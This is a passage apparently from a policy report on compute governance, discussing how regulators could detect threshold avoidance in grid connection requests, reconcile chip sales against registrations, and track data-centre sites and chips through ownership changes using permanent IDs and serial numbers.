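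Counts by broad size class do not show whether developers are keeping projects just below a threshold. ERCOT counted 157 medium-sized power users waiting for connections in April, and its September survey included 214 medium projects. That increase may be ordinary growth. To find out whether developers were avoiding the 75 MW threshold, ERCOT would have to check how many of them requested 70 to 74 MW.

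How a gap in the reconciliation changes over time can help explain it. A gap that stays at about 2% of sales each quarter suggests a steady error in the records, such as a wrong assumption about how many chips owners retire. A jump of 5,000 chips in a single quarter more likely comes from a few large shipments, which officials can trace. If a gap remains after officials have corrected the records and questioned the largest buyers, they should use it to choose sites for inspection.

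A site may also disappear from the register and return under a new owner. Most such changes are ordinary sales, but a register organised by company name would treat the old site as closed and the new one as unrelated, losing the site's history. Company names can be a poor guide even without a sale. When the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List in November 2026, it added six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that an official said were linked to Megaspeed. The listing doesn't show that any of them had re-registered a site, but a search for "Megaspeed" alone would have missed Speedmatrix, one of the six.

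A permanent number for each site, kept when the owner changes, would preserve the site's history. Chip serial numbers would do the same for hardware that moves. If one company reports selling 600 H100s and the buyer registers only 450, the serial numbers would show the authority which 150 to ask about.
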